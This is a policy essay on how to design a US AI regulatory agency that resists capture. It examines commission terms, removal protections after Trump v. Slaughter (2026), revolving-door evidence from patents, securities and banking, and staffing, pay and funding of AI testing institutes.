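Under the Graham-Warren bill in the U.S. Congress, one seat would fall vacant each year, but a single president would nominate all five of the first members and decide who got which term. If an AI agency started this way, the first members would probably write the original safety tests before the staggered terms had any effect. Congress could reduce this problem by making the agency's first rules expire after four years, so that a differently chosen commission would have to vote on them again.

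Neither bill rules out a second term, so a commissioner who wants one has a reason to please the president as the first term runs out. Both also let commissioners stay on for a while after their terms end, and during that time the president can replace them by getting the Senate to confirm a successor. A single, longer term with a firm end date would avoid both problems.

### What staggering can achieve

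On a five-member commission with one seat expiring each year, a president who starts with no allies gains a majority by filling the third vacancy, in the third year of a four-year term. Staggered terms therefore delay presidential control but do not prevent it.

Party balance usually shortens the delay. If the previous president's party holds three seats and the new president's party holds two, the new president only has to replace one opponent. If the seats expire in random order, the first vacancy has a 60 percent chance of being an opponent's seat. The president has a 30 percent chance of having to wait for the second vacancy and a 10 percent chance of having to wait for the third. Early resignations also shorten the delay. Chief Justice John Roberts notes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Lina Khan followed custom by leaving the Federal Trade Commission a few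 weeks after President Trump named a new chair.

Longer terms slow the process further. The Federal Reserve's board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two seats in four years and need eight years to fill a majority. Terms that long would suit an AI agency badly, because a commissioner whose term ended in 2026 would have taken office in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released.

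Having several members also makes an unlucky appointment less harmful. Imagine that each appointee has a 30 percent chance of favouring the industry, whatever the others are like. A single agency head would favour the industry 30 percent of the time. On a five-member commission, at least three members would have to favour it, and the chance of that is

10(0.3³ × 0.7²) + 5(0.3⁴ × 0.7) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

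or about 16 percent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five members favour the industry.

This advantage depends on the appointments being independent. If one cause determines all five, such as a president who owes the industry a favour, the chance returns to 30 percent, the same as for a single head. If a shared cause determines all five half the time, the chance is about 23 percent. Staggering helps because five annual appointments must span at least two presidential terms, but it cannot help much if every president recruits from the same few AI companies.

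A commission can even increase the risk of capture. If each of five appointees independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring the industry, a majority will do so 68 percent of the time. Adding seats makes the typical appointee's view more likely to prevail, so the quality of appointments still matters most.

### Independence from the president and from industry

The Civil Aeronautics Board, the best-known case of a regulator protecting incumbents, kept new airlines off the main routes for decades even though its members were protected from dismissal. They had six-year terms, no more than three of the five could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Minerals Management Service, which had the opposite failing of being too lenient, was part of the Interior Department and had no such protection.

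Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that protection from removal is not enough to stop capture. It blocks pressure that comes through the president, but an industry can still influence officials through their future careers, lobby Congress over the agency's budget, or supply most of the information the agency uses. Barkow therefore examined features that lawyers had tended to neglect, including the agency's source of funding, the jobs its officials may take afterwards, and its ability to publish information that helps the public put pressure on politicians.

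A 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis casts doubt on even the narrower claim that protection makes agencies independent of politicians. According to Zachary Price's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the study found little correlation between federal agencies' legal protections and their reputations for independence in practice. For example, Price writes that attorneys general long tried to keep their legal judgments independent, although presidents could always dismiss them. He also writes that President Biden's appointees at the FTC had protection but pursued an agenda that the White House supported.

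Protection from dismissal may still have an effect despite this finding. Congress may have given it to the agencies that faced the most political pressure, and those agencies might have been less independent without it. The study also concerns reputation, and an agency can have a reputation for resisting presidents while giving in to companies.

MacCarthy thinks the power to choose an agency's chair matters more than the power to fire its members, because the chair sets priorities. At the Federal Communications Commission, Tom Wheeler imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers under President Obama, and Ajit Pai repealed them under President Trump. Choosing the chair can also help to reform a captured agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) turned towards competition in the 1970s under new chairs, including the economist Alfred Kahn, while its members still had protection from dismissal.

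But protection can slow that kind of reform. Suppose three commissioners routinely waive safety tests for large AI companies because they trust the companies' engineers. They haven't taken bribes or neglected their duties, so a new president who promised stricter rules could not dismiss them. If their terms were the last three to expire, the president would have to wait until the third year to replace any of them.

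The protection was established in the case of William Humphrey, who joined the FTC in 1925 and is an awkward example for its defenders. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites a historian who found that Humphrey's main qualifications seemed to be party loyalty and close connections with timber companies that the FTC had recently investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him in 1933 to appoint someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. In 1935 the Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that the dismissal was illegal, but Humphrey had died by then, so only his heirs could benefit.

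Humphrey's connections show that a president may want to remove an official for good reasons that are hard to prove in court, although the connections do not prove that the timber industry captured the FTC. Protection from dismissal is most useful when presidents are more likely than commissioners to favour the industry, but Congress cannot know in advance when that will be true.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

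In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute required neglect or misconduct for dismissal, but he alleged neither and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that agency officials exercise this power for the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. His three examples of the FTC's executive power were writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court.

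The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect commissioners who exercise executive power from dismissal. An AI agency that wrote rules for developers and punished violations would exercise that kind of power, so the dismissal clause in the Graham-Warren bill would almost certainly fail in court.

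Roberts defended the result by arguing that voters should know whom to hold accountable if an agency uses its power badly. The argument also applies to capture, because a president needs votes from the households that pay for a favour to industry, while an obscure commissioner does not. It is strongest for decisions that voters notice. It is weaker for technical decisions such as a change to the method for counting training compute, which few voters would follow even though every frontier developer would.

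In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the other features of a commission are much less effective without protection from dismissal. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a fixed term at any time. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair. She wrote that Congress had designed these agencies so that presidents could not easily use them to punish enemies and reward allies.

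Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared part of her concern. He warned that a president can now coordinate the powers of many agencies, so a company that survives an investigation by one agency may face a rule from another. An AI company that dealt with several agencies would have a strong reason to stay in the president's favour. It would also have less need to win over individual commissioners, because a president it had persuaded could dismiss any who disagreed.

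The Court made one exception on the same day, for the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the justices voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the board while she challenged her dismissal. The majority held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, and that the governors' protection is constitutional. It relied on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had placed largely outside the president's control.

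It would be hard to find a precedent from the 1790s for an AI regulator, and some critics doubt that the Federal Reserve has one either. In *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Jed Shugerman agrees with Justice Clarence Thomas that the early banks had no executive power, while the Federal Reserve has a great deal. If so, the Court may have made the exception because the Federal Reserve is so important to the economy. Supporters of an AI agency could make the same argument about AI, but they would have to persuade a Court that barely protected the central bank.

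A more promising route is to separate testing from enforcement. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own functions, and he distinguished enforcement from powers to investigate and inform. Congress might therefore set up a protected body that tests frontier models and publishes the results, while an agency under the president decides on licences. The president could still overrule the testers, but the public would know that this had happened. It is unclear whether such a body could force a company to hand over a model, since a court might call that executive power. The ruling also gives supporters of private verifiers a new argument, because the president cannot dismiss a private verifier.

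### What Congress can still use

| Feature | Position after *Slaughter* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for commissioners | Lost wherever they exercise executive power | |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Still lawful | The president can end a term early |
| Senate consent | Unchanged | The president can leave a seat empty |
| Party balance | Still in force for now | The president can dismiss the other party's members |
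| Quorum | Available | Vacancies can stop all work |
| Supermajority votes | Available | A minority can block good decisions |
| Protection for lower officials | Unsettled | Courts may extend the ruling to them |

A fixed term now sets only the longest time an official can serve without reappointment. This still helps somewhat against capture, because an official who has grown too close to the industry eventually leaves even if no president fires them. Staggered terms still spread out a president's appointments if the president chooses not to fire anyone.

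Senate consent is probably the strongest remaining check on replacements. Berry (2026), in *Supreme Court Ends the Ninety-Year Experiment of Independent Agencies*, points out that the law on temporary appointments exempts the existing commissions, so a president cannot fill their seats with acting members. Even a single senator can sometimes use this check effectively. According to Price, Senator Thom Tillis held up all Federal Reserve confirmations until the government dropped a prosecutor's criminal investigation into the Federal Reserve's building renovation.

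The Graham-Warren bill would have weakened this check by letting the president install an acting commissioner for up to 210 days if a seat was still empty 90 days after the first nomination. That was a reasonable precaution against a slow Senate when presidents could dismiss commissioners only for good reason. After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss a commissioner, nominate a successor, wait 90 days and install an ally as acting commissioner. An AI bill should leave this provision out.

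Berry expects most commissions to end up with three Republicans and two empty seats. If each appointee has a 30 percent chance of favouring the industry, the chance of an industry majority is about 22 percent among three members, compared with 16 percent among five. The real increase could be larger, because one president might have chosen all three.

Congress could respond by requiring a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that on a commission with a bare partisan majority, this rule would require at least one vote from the minority party. The effect on capture depends on whether the industry wants the agency to act or to do nothing.

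| Design | Chance that industry allies can push a decision through | Chance that they can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 30% | 30% |
| Five members, three votes needed | 16% | 16% |
| Five members, four votes needed | 3% | 47% |
| Three members left, two votes needed | 22% | 22% |

Under a four-vote rule, industry allies could almost never win a favour, such as a waiver from a safety test. But any two of them could block a new safety rule, or keep a rival's model off the market if approval also needed four votes. A better design would require four votes for waivers and exemptions and three for everything else.

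A quorum rule has a similar limitation, because it discourages dismissals less when companies can release models without the agency's approval. If an agency needs four of its five members to act and the president dismisses two, its work stops until the Senate confirms a replacement. New models that need approval would then have to wait, so AI companies would press the president to fill the seats. If companies could release models without approval, they might be happy to leave the seats empty, because the agency could not enforce its rules.

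### Protecting the people who run the tests

Agency staff may need protection from dismissal more than commissioners do. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the danger is that someone in the agency finds damaging evidence and hides it. In an AI agency, that person would often be an engineer who runs safety tests. Price argues that job security also matters more to career staff, because a dismissed commissioner can expect to find other work, while an agency employee may depend on the salary.

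The president could still control policy if Congress protected the engineers from dismissal. An agency head could overrule a failed test, but only openly and against the staff's advice. Price thinks this kind of protection should survive *Slaughter* as long as someone who answers to the president can reverse the engineers' decisions.

The law on protecting officials from dismissal is unsettled. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to protect some lower officers appointed by department heads, but it recently described this exception to the president's removal power as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. The Under Secretary of Commerce in the FRONTIER Act would probably not qualify, because that official could raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. An engineer who only reported test results would be more likely to qualify.

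The government has also been reducing protection in other ways. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands of federal positions into a category without the usual civil service protection. To keep the agency's testers out of that category, Congress could state in the statute that they do not make policy. It could also prohibit dismissing them because of a test result, and require the agency to keep their original reports so that there would be evidence if anyone changed a result.

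### Direct presidential control

In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of its models. The order shows how an AI regulator might operate if it answered directly to the White House, although it did not depend on *Slaughter*, because the president could already dismiss the commerce secretary at will. Law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call direct presidential control of private business "presidential regulation".

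The order hurt a leading developer, so it is not evidence that the industry had captured the department. But it showed every developer how much the government's goodwill is worth. If a company earned $50 million a day from two models, a three-week suspension would cost it more than $1 billion. For the company, spending a small part of that on lobbyists, donations and friendly relations with the president's advisers would be a sensible precaution.

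A protected commission would probably not have prevented the suspension. The Commerce Department would have kept its export powers unless Congress limited them, and the president could have used them even if the commission disagreed. To prevent a similar suspension, Congress would have to make the commission's procedure the only way to restrict a model's release, except perhaps in a short emergency. One argument for leaving the president some power is that a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might need restricting before five commissioners could meet and vote.

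Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, sees early signs of closer control at the FTC. Days after the ruling, the FTC issued an AI policy statement asserting that its consumer protection statute could override some state AI laws, while acknowledging that the statute does not expressly do so. The statement closely matched the administration's wish for a single national policy. Because Trump had removed the Democratic commissioners more than a year earlier, the statement is weak evidence of the ruling's effect, but it better supports Sotomayor's point that a commission changes once everyone who might disagree has gone.

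### Independence rules in the European Union

*Slaughter* does not apply in the EU, where data protection law gives regulators strong safeguards. Under the GDPR, each national privacy authority must act with complete independence. Its members serve for at least four years, and a government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken earlier data protection law when it replaced its privacy office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's term early. A government therefore cannot avoid the rule by reorganising the agency.

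The EU expects similar independence abroad. MacCarthy warns that *Slaughter* jeopardizes the EU-US data transfer agreement because the agreement relies partly on the FTC to protect Europeans' data. American companies that handle European data therefore have a commercial reason to want a more independent FTC.

The AI Act is less strict. It requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but does not set terms of office or limit dismissals for most of them. However, governments must assign oversight of high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts to their data protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions of independence.

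The European Commission, rather than any of these national authorities, is the main regulator of frontier developers. It supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, which gives them some distance from a country that wants to help its own AI company. But all the commissioners normally take office together for five years, so their terms are not staggered, and the Commission's president can require any of them to resign. The Commission also promotes European industry, and a commissioner who wants Europe to have a successful frontier developer may be lenient towards one even without instructions from a government.

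## Expert staff, pay and the revolving door

A commissioner who is protected from dismissal still needs expertise to decide whether a model is safe. An agency without its own experts has to rely on what the developer's engineers say. But most people who understand frontier models work for AI companies, used to work for them, or hope to. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that companies can exploit an agency's ignorance by overwhelming the agency with complex information or sharing only the evidence that suits them.

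In the earlier approval example, a safe model always passes the safety test and an unsafe model passes a third of the time. Suppose a developer with an unsafe model runs the test six times and reports only two passes. An agency that started out 50 percent confident that the model was safe, and thought the test had been run only twice, would now be 90 percent confident. With six runs, the developer has a 65 percent chance of getting at least two passes. An agency that could run the test itself, or knew to ask for the complete records, would probably discover the problem.

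### What an expertise requirement can secure

Congress could require expertise from the agency's commissioners, its staff or its outside advisers.

| Who must be expert | What this can secure | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Leaders who can question both their staff and the companies | Independence from the industry, or knowledge that stays current |
| Staff | The ability to run tests and check a developer's claims | Commissioners who act on the results |
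| Advisory panels | Specialist knowledge that the agency needs only occasionally | Any power over the decision |

The staff requirement matters most, because five commissioners cannot test a model themselves. A commission also needs members who understand courts, budgets and the people the technology affects, so requiring AI expertise for every seat would be a mistake. Arkansas requires one of its three utility commissioners to be a lawyer. An AI statute could similarly reserve one or two of five seats for technical experts.

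The statute's definition of expertise can decide who the agency hires. If it required five years' experience training frontier models, nearly everyone who qualified would come from a handful of companies. A better definition would also admit people who find security flaws, design clinical trials, investigate aircraft accidents or handle dangerous pathogens. They would need to learn about AI, but they already know how to look for ways a system might fail.

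The SEC's enforcement division illustrates the risk of recruiting too narrowly. Lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders have experience of finding financial fraud. Yet ProMarket reported that none of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had worked for the firms that bring such suits, and only five of the enforcement lawyers identified in 2019 had done such work. The article suggests that this may reflect cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook. It may also reflect pay or the lawyers' own preferences, but either way the agency hears less from people used to opposing companies.

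Advisory panels can have the same problem. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines before the AI Act, had 52 members, four of them ethicists. Von Knebel reports that the group removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens, and that one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". A statute could limit the share of panel members with financial ties to developers. It could also allow those members to answer technical questions but not to vote on the advice.

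### Why the revolving door could make officials lenient or strict

An official who hopes to join an AI company may go easy on it. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. But the official could instead be strict, because handling a difficult investigation is a good way to show skill. This is called the human capital or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis.

The prediction depends on why the company hires the official. A company that wants influence over the official's former colleagues has little use for someone who antagonised the company, while one that wants help with complicated rules may prefer the official who enforced them best. In the collusion condition, a future job raises k if the official can earn it with a favour, and r if the official can earn it with honest work.

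Strict officials may still serve the public badly. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, whose evidence on banking appears below, point out that regulators might favour complex rules because complexity makes their own knowledge more valuable. At an AI agency, such rules could raise the fixed cost of compliance and so entrench the largest developers.

Share prices show that former regulators are valuable to their new employers. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* covers executives whom American financial firms hired from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to the industry. Investors may have expected favours or better management of the rules, and the share prices do not show which.

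### Evidence from patents, securities and banking

The strongest evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them, then traced which examiners later joined those firms. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications.

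Several features of the study make it less likely that examiners were more generous to their future employers because they liked those firms, or that they joined them because the firms filed good applications. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, and the researchers compared decisions by the same examiner on different firms. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, which suggests that they wanted to please anyone who might hire them. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a sign that the inventions were less important.

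Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made an explicit deal. An examiner who merely avoids annoying a possible employer would produce the same pattern.

Junior patent examiners have a lot of discretion, and busy supervisors often approve their decisions without much checking. The result therefore applies best to an AI agency that lets one engineer decide whether a model has passed, and less well to a release decision watched by several commissioners and the press. But an AI engineer has fewer possible employers than a patent examiner and much more money at stake, so the temptation could be greater.

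Evidence from the SEC suggests the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive.

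SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher while at the agency. Damages were 28 percent higher when the future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were about 7 percent more likely. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where personal connections may have mattered more.

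The study could not cover cases that the SEC chose not to bring. This is a serious gap for AI, because the most valuable favour an official could do a company might be to ignore a worrying test result before anyone opens a case. The SEC lawyers also showed their skill in court, where future employers could see it. An AI agency's trial lawyers could do the same, but its testers might not be able to unless the agency published their work.

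Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 35,000 online CVs to follow American bank regulators over 25 years. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. They think this fits regulatory schooling better than favours, but they call the test "naïve to some extent" because it cannot detect a favour by an individual. Banks in trouble might also hire former regulators for their connections.

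They also found that about 88 percent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best educated left soonest, and more people left during economic booms. An AI agency would probably lose staff fastest when the industry was growing quickly, which may also be when the agency had the most new models to test.

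The revolving door may also have more effect on which cases officials start than on how hard they pursue them. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines a restriction on jobs after leaving the SEC, which began to cover highly paid staff in 2014. The affected lawyers then increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the prospect of private work had made them lenient. This fits the earlier SEC study if lawyers who want to leave bring fewer cases but pursue them vigorously. An AI agency should therefore review decisions to close an inquiry as carefully as decisions to punish a company.

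### Waiting periods

American officials can usually join a company they regulated as soon as they leave government. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains that federal law mostly restricts lobbying and representing clients, with tighter rules for a few groups such as bank examiners. An official who worked substantially on a particular case may never represent anyone before the government in that case, according to the government ethics guidance *Post-Employment*. Senior officials may not contact their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year, but they can advise their new employer behind the scenes. Without a special rule, an AI tester could therefore leave the agency and immediately start helping a developer prepare for the same tests.

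A ban on taking the job would prevent that, but it might not remove the temptation to do favours. If a job paid an extra $400,000 a year for ten years, waiting a year would cost the official $400,000 of that $4 million. The wait does more to protect secrets. After a year, the agency may have replaced its tests, and the official will know less about rivals' newest models.

The evidence on whether such laws change decisions is discouraging. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared electricity prices in American states that adopted restrictions at different times between 1960 and 1996. If the laws reduced capture, utility commissioners should have kept prices lower. Industrial prices were 5 to 9 percent lower in the first four years after a law, but the effect then disappeared. Law and Long found no significant effect on residential or commercial prices.

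Even the temporary effect may be overestimated, because industrial prices in these states were already 3 to 4 percent lower in the years before the laws, although that difference could have been chance. Law and Long suggest that prices later rose because utilities had to recover their costs, or because the companies found other ways to influence commissioners. Only the second explanation applies to an AI agency that judges safety and does not set prices, since companies could switch to lobbying or donations.

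Revolving-door laws may also have changed who served. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) examined 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose states barred them from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. Commissioners under revolving-door laws also had less expertise. The sample was small, and states with and without these laws may have differed in other ways, but a loss of expertise would be especially harmful to an AI agency.

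Officials can also avoid a restriction tied to salary by keeping their pay below the threshold. The one-year federal limit on contacting a former agency applies only above a set base salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined federal payroll records and found officials at 33 agencies clustered just below that threshold. They estimate that 49 percent of regulators at those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar clustering among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted later lobbying by those above a salary threshold. An AI agency should base its waiting periods on the decisions an official handles, not on salary. With a salary threshold, a pay rise meant to keep a good engineer could give them a reason to refuse it or leave.

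Longer cooling-off periods may achieve little. Using a mathematical model of the federal workforce, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of workers by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. These effects are small partly because officials can avoid the restriction by staying below the salary threshold, so a ban that nobody could avoid might have larger benefits and larger drawbacks. The researchers suggest that better supervision inside agencies could do more.

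A reasonable rule for an AI agency would bar officials, for one year after they leave, from working for any developer whose model they had judged. The agency could keep paying their salaries during that year, which at $190,000 each would cost $1.9 million for ten departures a year. Assigning each tester to only a few developers would leave them free to join the others immediately, though the patent evidence suggests that testers might still try to please the whole industry.

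### Shares and recusal

A researcher who joins the agency from an AI company may still own shares in it. Suppose the shares are worth $2 million and a decision to delay the company's new model would reduce their value by 5 percent. The decision would cost the researcher $100,000, more than half of a $190,000 salary. Federal law already forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, with some exemptions, but a ban on owning shares in any AI developer would be easier to enforce.

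Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, and a large tax bill on the sale could put off good candidates. Federal tax law lets officials who have to sell for ethics reasons defer the tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. The agency's rules on selling shares should also cover options, promises of future shares and investments held by a spouse. If someone could not sell before starting, the agency could keep that person off work involving any frontier developer, because a decision against a rival can be as profitable to a shareholder as a favour to the company itself.

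Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. It suits former employees who no longer own shares but still have friends at the company or a reputation that depends on its success. How much recusal disrupts the agency's work depends on where the agency recruits. If six of its twelve testers came from the same developer, half the team could not examine that developer's models. Recruiting from universities, security firms and other agencies would make recusal much less disruptive.

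These rules should not treat past employment as proof of bias. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. At the Federal Communications Commission, Tom Wheeler imposed the net neutrality rules although he had led lobbying groups for the cable and wireless industries, and Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer, later repealed them.

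### Pay and staffing at the US and UK institutes

Even a modest pay gap can draw people away, as with patent examiners. After two years, examiners typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000 in 2024, including incentive pay, while those with law degrees could start at as much as $160,000 in a private firm. The gap in AI is far larger. Leading developers were advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 a year in 2025, excluding shares. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, was offering up to about £145,000. A deputy secretary, the second most senior official in an American federal department, earned about $199,000 in 2021, judging by the salary threshold in the country's ethics law.

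The US counterpart of the British institute is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that in 2024 it had about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the UK institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to spend over several years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the American budget at $10 million a year in November, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. If each expert costs $500,000 in salary, equipment and overheads, that budget would cover 20 people and leave nothing for a large computing bill.

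The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Higher salaries would not solve this, since an expert who can easily find other work has little reason to accept a job that may last only a few months.

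People already move between the two institutes and the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, became the UK institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves show how hard it would be to staff a testing body while excluding everyone with ties to the industry, though none of them is evidence of a favour.

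A larger budget for the American centre has some support. Representative Jay Obernolte has said that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and the president's science adviser agreed in January that it would benefit from more resources. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. This counts against the view that AI companies always want a weak regulator, although the centre has no power to punish them.

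With $100 million, an agency could pay 50 leading experts $400,000 each and still have $80 million for other staff and computing. It would not need to match the best private offers, because some people will accept less money to serve the public or to get unusual access to several companies' models. Higher pay is worth offering because it would help the agency hire and keep good people, though it would not prevent collusion on its own.

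### Borrowed staff and in-house testing

An agency can get expertise more quickly through secondments, in which one organisation lends an employee to another for a fixed period. Britain brings financial specialists into government this way, and Singapore also sends officials into companies. Canada plans to place 50 outside leaders in its public service. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* similarly invited AI experts to apply for guest research posts as well as ordinary federal jobs.

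An engineer on loan from a company may favor it, because it will decide their next promotion. If that company is a frontier developer, the engineer should not judge its models or see its rivals' secrets. Training permanent staff or helping to build general testing software would be safer work. The agency should also require borrowed experts to document their methods, or it will have to ask the industry for help again when they leave.

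In-house testing reduces the agency's dependence on what developers say. The American centre has shown that a small government team can do some of this work. NIST published the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre could test the model without Z.ai's help because the company had published its parameters. For a closed model, the agency would also need enough computing power to test it and a legal right to see it before release, including versions without the usual safeguards.

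The agency does not have to repeat every test. If a developer misreports one result in ten and cannot predict which 20 results the agency will check, the agency has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false report. A few skilled testers can therefore make lying risky. Private verifiers could do more of the routine work, but the agency would still need people who could tell when a verifier had done it badly.

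### Fees from the industry

The FDA pays for much of its expertise with fees from drug companies. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency had to meet review deadlines. It hired more reviewers, and the typical time to approve a new drug fell from about two years in the early 1990s to about one year by the end of the decade. That was a large benefit to patients waiting for a useful drug.

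Critics argue that the fees made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. Von Knebel lists them among his examples of capture and says that faster approvals came with more withdrawals of unsafe drugs. But this doesn't show that dependence on fees caused the withdrawals. A strict deadline might lead reviewers to accept weaker evidence even if taxpayers paid their salaries. Faster approval also meant more drugs reached American patients first, so dangers that might once have appeared abroad appeared in the United States instead.

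A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not lose that money by refusing an application. The better argument that the FDA depends on the industry is that the fee programme expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its next set of goals with the industry before Congress votes on renewal. If the programme lapsed, the FDA could lose many of its reviewers. The industry therefore has some influence over how the whole agency works, even if it cannot buy a particular approval.

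An AI agency could use fees without copying that arrangement. Congress could make the fee permanent and set it by a formula, so that the agency would never have to negotiate its income with developers. Basing the fee on revenue would also protect smaller companies. To raise $100 million from developers with $100 billion in combined revenue, the agency would charge each company 0.1 percent of its revenue. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay $600,000, whereas it would pay $10 million if ten companies split the total equally.

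Revenue-based fees make the agency financially dependent on a company that dominates the market. If a developer earned half the industry's revenue, it would pay half the agency's budget, and an order suspending its main model could reduce the agency's income the following year. Congress could guarantee the budget from general taxation and send the fees to the Treasury, so that the agency's testers would keep their jobs whatever they found.

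## Transparency and public participation

Even if an agency's testers have secure jobs and reliable funding, their superiors can ignore what they find. Outsiders will notice only if the agency publishes the results. Such transparency helps people detect a favour, usually after the agency has granted it. Participation lets people supply facts and objections before the agency decides. An agency could offer one without the other, by publishing every document but accepting no comments, or by holding crowded hearings and then deciding in a private meeting.

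### How openness changes an official's incentives

Transparency makes exposure more likely. In the earlier example, an official who could enjoy 1 percent of a favour's value had a 20 percent chance of losing $3 million, enough to deter favours worth up to $60 million. If published meeting logs and test results raised the chance of exposure to 60 percent, the expected loss would rise to $1.8 million. That would deter favours worth up to $180 million, but not the $500 million favour in the example.

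Meeting logs show who had access to officials. Published test results let a university or a rival company check the agency's judgment, and written reasons let anyone compare a decision with the previous one. Funding disclosures show who is paying an apparently independent expert.

Meeting logs have already made it possible to study lobbying at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' important rules for the president. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*, the political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used a database of OIRA's meetings to compare lobbying with changes in the rules. Rules changed more when more groups lobbied, and the process tended to favour businesses, which usually wanted weaker rules. The correlation does not prove that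 lobbying caused the changes, because contentious rules may attract both lobbyists and edits.

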